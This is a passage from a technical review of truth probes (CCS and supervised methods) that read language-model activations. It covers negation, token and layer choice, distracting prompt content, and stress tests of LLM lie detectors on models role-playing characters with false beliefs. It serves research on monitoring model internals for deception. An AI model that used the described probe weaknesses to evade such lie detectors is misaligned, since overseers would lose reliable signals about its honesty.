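Replacing a word with its opposite can also reverse the direction that separates true statements from false ones. This happened between statements with "larger" and "smaller" in LLaMA-2-13B, but in LLaMA-2-70B both kinds separated in a common direction. Bürger and colleagues found that statements with "smaller" separated only along $t_G$ in Llama 3 8B, so that model seems to represent them as neither affirmative nor negated.

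On both of the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on number comparisons, whether with CCS or either of the two supervised methods, were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two tasks have little vocabulary in common, so the CCS probes can't simply have been detecting "larger" or "smaller".

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions influence the model's judgements. They shifted the activations of false statements along each direction and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", and did the reverse for true statements. In the table, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated the shifted statements like unshifted statements with the opposite truth value. The first number in each cell is for false statements and the second is for true ones.

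| Training sentences | Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | CCS | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.96 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | difference of averages (supervised) | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | CCS | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.57 / 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | difference of averages (supervised) | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |

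On the 13-billion-parameter model, the CCS direction learned from number comparisons classified the Spanish statements almost perfectly but had little effect on the model's answers about them. High accuracy on a new topic therefore does not show that the model uses the direction to judge truth.

A pair can also end in opposite words, such as "correct" and "incorrect" in the prompts that Schouten and colleagues used. These pairs have the main advantage of an appended answer, since the same two opposites appear in every pair, at the token that the probe reads.

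### Appending answers to a statement and its opposite

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, combine the two constructions. They pair a harmful statement with a safe one that contradicts it, then append Yes and No to each, which gives four texts. They train CCS as usual on the Yes and No texts, with the loss unchanged. Their method, polarity-aware CCS, adds two measures of whether the trained probe treats opposite statements consistently.

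Let $x$ be the safe statement and $\bar x$ the harmful one, with a plus sign for Yes and a minus sign for No. The contradiction index is

$$\text{CI} = p(x^+)\,p(\bar x^+) + p(x^-)\,p(\bar x^-).$$

It is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The other measure, polar consistency, compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other:

$$\text{PC} = \pm\tfrac12\Big[\big(p(x^+) - p(\bar x^-)\big)^2 + \big(p(x^-) - p(\bar x^+)\big)^2\Big].$$

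The sign is positive if the Yes texts and the No texts favour the same statement, and negative if they favour different ones. Polar consistency, despite its name, is ideally close to zero. The first row of the table is an example from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the other rows are further cases calculated with their formulas.

| Probe | Safe, Yes | Safe, No | Harmful, Yes | Harmful, No | PC | CI |
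|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts both statements | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Always outputs 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accepts whichever statement lacks "not" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the last row's pair, the harmful statement contains "not". If the safe statement contained it instead, the probabilities would switch places, but both measures would stay the same. A probe that detects only "not" can therefore get nearly ideal values on both measures, so they have to be interpreted alongside the probe's accuracy. In the dataset of explicit negations, "not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so such a probe would be only slightly better than chance at telling them apart.

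Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, probe accuracy reached 75% in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. The median contradiction index at that accuracy was 0.41, about what a probe would get if it scored one statement 0.71 and its opposite 0.29. Even the more accurate probes therefore separated the statements only moderately.

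They also compared explicit negations with reworded opposites, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". In the larger models, the two kinds of pair differed on average by 0.03 in polar consistency and 0.07 in the contradiction index. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the measures much more, by 0.27 and 0.32. The probes' outputs therefore depended on the word "not" itself, not just on having an extra word in that position. However, the comparison included only layers with an accuracy of at least 62.5%, and selecting those layers requires labels.

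High accuracy on these datasets does not establish that the probe detects truth, because a probe that detects hostility towards a group would also separate safe from harmful statements. A probe that is consistent under negation could still be detecting a character's beliefs, since a character who believes that Paris is in Spain will also reject the statement that Paris is not in Spain.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers under the same character prompt. The researchers, who again include Bürger, call for training data in which truth does not correlate with competing concepts.

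## Which token and which layer are read

The two texts of a contrast pair are identical until the appended answer. A model that predicts each token from the ones before it therefore computes the same activations for both texts before the answer, and the contrast difference there is exactly zero. So a probe can only use the answer's own token or a later one. In most prompts the answer comes last, which also makes it easy to compare the probe with the model's own answers.

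The choice of layer is much freer. Burns and colleagues used the last one for simplicity, but in a next-token predictor the last layer has a narrow function. The model turns its activation $\phi$ at the last token into a probability for every possible next token $k$,

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(u_k^\top \phi)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^\top \phi)},$$

where $u_k$ is a vector of weights for that token. Nothing else in the model uses this activation. After "Are cats mammals? No", the next token might be a full stop, a line break or the start of an explanation, and all of these are plausible whether or not the answer is correct. Truth may therefore have little effect on the prediction, and it need not be prominent in the last layer. Activations in earlier layers also feed into the processing of later tokens, where it may matter more whether a statement was true.

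### Words after the answer

If a probe detects truth, it should still work when applied a few words after the answer. Roger tested this in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* by adding a full stop, the confirmation "That's right!" or the request "Mark for this question:" to both texts of each pair. He compared CCS at the last layer and eight layers earlier, in GPT-J and the UnifiedQA encoder.

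None of the endings affected accuracy on UnifiedQA at either layer. On GPT-J, the full stop did not reduce accuracy, but the confirmation and the request for a mark made CCS much less accurate at the last layer on some datasets. Logistic regression remained as accurate as before. At layer 20 of 28, the added words reduced CCS's accuracy much less. Without them, CCS was about equally accurate at both layers.

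Roger speculates that because an encoder represents the text for the decoder, information about truth should be most available in the encoder's last layer. GPT-J also builds up this information, but its final layers convert it into a prediction of the next token and may discard whatever does not help with that prediction. If so, an ending that changes what comes next would make truth harder to read from the last layer but not from the middle ones.

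Roger acknowledges that this does not explain why logistic regression still worked at the last layer, since no probe could have recovered information that the final layers had discarded. Mallen and Belrose found related evidence in their models, which answer wrongly when "Bob" is in the prompt. They trained logistic regression with correct labels on last-layer activations, and its AUROC on hard questions was 0.862 for Bob and 0.867 for Alice. The last layer therefore encoded the correct answer almost as well when the model was about to give a wrong one.

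A loss of salience would fit both results better than a loss of information. As with the CommonClaim instructions, if the final layers of GPT-J only scaled down the activations along the truth direction, logistic regression would be just as accurate, but an unsupervised method might find some other feature instead. Measuring the variance along that direction at both layers, with and without the added words, would test this.

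The request for a mark fits the original explanation less well than the confirmation does. A mark should depend on whether the answer was correct, so truth should help predict the next token. However, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was not trained as a chatbot, may not predict marks this way. The confirmation endorses both the true and the false answer, which could weaken the contrast between the two texts even in a model whose last layer represented truth prominently.

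The 2022 results for GPT-J may include an effect of this kind, because one release of the code added an end-of-sequence marker after the answer. Schouten and Bloem found that a full stop can also hurt performance. On Llama 2, it reduced the top-component method to near chance on three datasets where CCS still worked.

### When the model's output is uninformative

In another experiment from 2022, Burns and colleagues put the answer before the review instead of at the end of the prompt. They used the sentence "The following movie review expresses a positive sentiment", or the same sentence with "negative", so the last token belonged to the review. They tested 1,000 Amazon reviews on a version of DeBERTa that, unlike the one in their main experiments, had no extra training on textual entailment.

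DeBERTa was trained to fill in hidden words. When no word is hidden, its most likely output at each position is usually the word already there, which doesn't indicate whether the review is favourable. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy at the last token, compared with about 94% in the main experiments. Burns and colleagues also measured how much more probable "positive" was than "negative" in the model's output at that token. Predictions based on how this changed between the two texts of a pair were 71.6% accurate after calibration.

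The DeBERTa result shows that CCS does not need to read the answer's own token or an informative output. But DeBERTa reads in both directions and does not have to predict a next word at the end of the text, which makes it more like UnifiedQA's encoder than like GPT-J. The result also comes from one prompt and one easy dataset. The same prompt would be a good test for a next-token predictor, which would have to retain information about the stated sentiment throughout the review.

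The misleading prefix, which contains absurd answers to seven questions, can be used to compare two places within one model. The table shows accuracy on UnifiedQA, averaged over the ten datasets.

| | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own calibrated answers | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CCS, decoder activations | 81.0% | 73.5% |
| CCS, encoder activations | 82.1% | 83.8% |

The prefix reduced CCS's accuracy almost as much as that of the model's own answers when CCS read activations near the output, but not at all when it read activations in the encoder. The model's predictions for film reviews suggest why. Without the prefix, the two most probable words were "positive" and "negative". With it, Burns and colleagues found that the most probable words were mostly irrelevant and included many numbers, probably because several of the absurd answers in the prefix were numbers. Decoder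 activations used to predict such words may represent the correct answer less prominently.

However, the two rows for CCS differ in input as well as depth. To obtain encoder activations, Burns and colleagues gave the encoder the question and answer together. For decoder activations, they gave the question to the encoder and only the answer to the decoder. The encoder's advantage could come partly from reading both together. The top-component method was still affected in the encoder, where it dropped from 78.8% to 76.7%.

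Roger found that CCS worked best on UnifiedQA at the encoder's last layer, while Burns and colleagues report that the middle of the network was better than the end for UnifiedQA and T5. These findings may be consistent, because the encoder's last layer is in the middle of an encoder-decoder network. On GPT-J, Burns and colleagues found only a slight advantage for the middle layers, but their prompts had no distracting words after the answer.

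### Distractions at every depth

Choosing a different layer may not stop probes from finding inserted words and opinions instead of truth. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion at every layer that Farquhar and colleagues tried. Accuracy on ordinary prompts also depended little on the layer, although layer 30 of 80 was often a good choice.

This makes sense if the model represents her opinion along with other information about the text, such as the content of the review. A feature that the model extracts from the text and uses in further processing could be prominent throughout the network, while one that appears only because the last layer is preparing to predict the next word should be weaker in the middle layers.

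Cluster normalization helped with random words at all four depths that Laurito and colleagues compared in the smaller models, so the words seem to have been a distraction at each of those depths too. With Alice's opinion, they describe its benefit to CCS as consistent at three of the depths but omit the halfway point. The TruthfulQA results remained too unclear to interpret at other layers.

Reading a different layer can help when the model represents truth but another feature is more salient in the last layer. It cannot help when a competing feature is more salient at every layer, or when the model never computes the correct answer. If supervised probes have low accuracy at every layer, that would suggest the model never computes the answer. If they have high accuracy but the unsupervised probe consistently follows the competing feature, that would suggest the feature is more salient than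 truth at every layer.

The training questions can matter as much as the layer. Mallen and Belrose trained CCS on easy questions with Alice's name in the prompt and tested it on hard ones with Bob's. On average, CCS recovered 54% of the performance gap between a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and one trained on Alice's correct answers. When the training set included all the questions, with both names and every level of difficulty, CCS recovered only 15%, even with correct labels to choose its sign. The top-component method fell from 54% to 36%. This may be because the larger set varied in more ways unrelated to truth, such as the name in the prompt, which gave the probes more features to find.

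### The end-of-turn token

Chat models mark the end of each message with a special token that has little meaning of its own. A probe that reads this token therefore reads the same token after every message, whatever the last word was. In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues tested how much this matters for a supervised truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B.

The probe was a logistic regression trained on true and false statements, with and without "not", about the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words. One version read the last token of the statement and the other read the end-of-turn token. The researchers measured the AUROC for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in five tests.

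| Test | Last token of the statement | End-of-turn token |
|---|---|---|
| Characters with false beliefs, each answer under its own prompt | 0.628 | 0.900 |
| The same answers, all under the character's prompt | 0.607 | 0.898 |
| The incorrect answer is more probable | 0.982 | 0.923 |
| The incorrect answer matches a character's belief | 0.621 | 0.465 |
| The incorrect answer follows the formatting instruction | 0.070 | 0.164 |

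In the first test, the model answered each question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probe had to rank the assistant's correct answers above the character's false ones. The prompt that introduces the character makes this easier because it reveals which answer is false. The second test removed this clue by putting both answers after the character's prompt.

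The third test is a game in which false answers earn points. After a series of mostly false answers, the model assigns false answers a higher probability than true ones. A probe that detected probability instead of truth would rank every false answer higher and score 0. The original probe scored 0.982, so it was almost unaffected by probability. The version that read the end-of-turn token was slightly more affected.

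Most of the improvement must come from something other than greater sensitivity to probability. Under the character's prompt in the second test, false answers are usually more probable than true ones, yet the score rose by slightly more than in the first test. Greater sensitivity to probability could still explain part of the gain in the first test, where the correct answer was the more probable one in about 83% of the pairs, as well as the loss in the third test, the game.

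The other two tests show problems that the new token did not fix. In one, the prompt states that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to give either answer. In the other, the prompt requires an answer in square brackets, but the correct number appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Both versions of the probe mostly picked the wrong number in the required format.

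Changing the training data did fix this. Von Klinski and colleagues first put the statements into a chat format, which had mixed effects. They then added questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer but the label still marks the correct one as true. The resulting probe scored 0.980 and 0.976 in the first two tests and 1.000 in the last three. An unsupervised method cannot use this fix directly, because the fix depends on labels to separate truth from obedience.

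The ablation may also partly reflect layer depth, since the researchers normally choose a layer separately for each probe. A supervised result also does not show how reading the end-of-turn token would affect contrast pairs. Both halves of a pair would then be read at the same token instead of at "Yes" or "No", but the activations there could still contain information about the answer word.

Ending every prompt in the same way might have a similar advantage. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments on Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap between Bob's wrong answers and Alice's correct ones with a single template, but −1% with a mixture of at least ten differently worded templates per dataset. When they ended every prompt in the mixture with "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 52%. The top-component method recovered 59% with a single template, 6% with the mixture and 64% with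 the common question. The question makes the tokens around the answer more comparable, but it also asks the model to judge the statement, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

### Choosing a layer without labels

A researcher without labels for the difficult questions may still have labels for easy ones. Mallen and Belrose use such labels in a simple rule. They train a probe at every layer $l$ and measure its AUROC, $A_l$, on new questions of the kind used for training. A layer counts as informative if

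$$A_l - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(A_{\max} - 0.5),$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the highest AUROC at any layer. If the best layer reaches 0.90, for example, every layer with at least 0.88 is informative. They choose the earliest one, or the middle layer of the model if none qualifies.

The rule favours early layers because supervised probes in later layers sometimes predict what the model will output instead of what is true. The two coincide on Alice's questions, so the problem can be detected only with Bob, whose answers are wrong. CCS and the top-component method rarely had this problem. Across all layers and models, their AUROC on Alice's easy questions predicted their AUROC on Bob's hard ones well, and much better than it did for supervised probes. Labels for easy questions may therefore be more useful for choosing the layer of an unsupervised probe than of a supervised one, although the unsupervised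 probes often had a low AUROC.

Labels can also lead to a bad choice of layer if the labelled examples are too similar to the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues normally choose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training examples. For a probe trained to distinguish statements that follow an instruction to be honest from those that follow an instruction to be dishonest, this method gave layer 4 of 80. A very early layer can register the word "dishonest" without representing whether anything is true. In the first test with characters, the probe scored 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22, which the researchers chose using a separate set of role-play examples. Validating on questions in a different format from the training set is therefore safer.

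That probe was still unreliable at the later layer. With all the answers under the character's prompt, it scored 0.472 at layer 4 and 0.438 at layer 22.

Without labels, the obvious criterion for choosing where to probe is the unsupervised loss. Burns and colleagues used it to decide between the encoder and the decoder, choosing the decoder for T0 and the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA. But a low loss shows only that the probe has found some consistent and confident feature, such as negation in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments. Choosing a layer by its loss can therefore favour the one where a feature other than truth is most prominent.

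Another option is to train a probe at every layer and compare their predictions. If the predictions change abruptly between two layers, different features are probably dominant before and after the change, and reading questions on which the probes disagree may reveal what those features are. Agreement is less informative because probes at every layer can pick up the same feature other than truth, as they would have with Alice's opinion on Chinchilla.

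The depths that worked in these experiments vary considerably, which counts against the simplest rule, a fixed depth. Layer 30 is 38% of the way through Chinchilla, while the better of the two GPT-J layers is at 71%. Laurito and colleagues read Mistral-7B at 75%, after preliminary experiments in which probes were most accurate between 50% and 90% of the way through. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on layers between 23% and 45% of the way through Llama 3.3 70B. For a next-token predictor, the evidence supports starting somewhere in the middle, but it doesn't favor a particular layer.

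If researchers use test accuracy to choose the layer, they should measure the final accuracy on other questions. A probe that guesses at random on 400 test questions averages 52% when scored with the better of the two possible labellings. The best of 40 independent probes like this would average about 56%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so trying 40 layers would inflate accuracy by less than this, but a useless probe would still look slightly better than chance.
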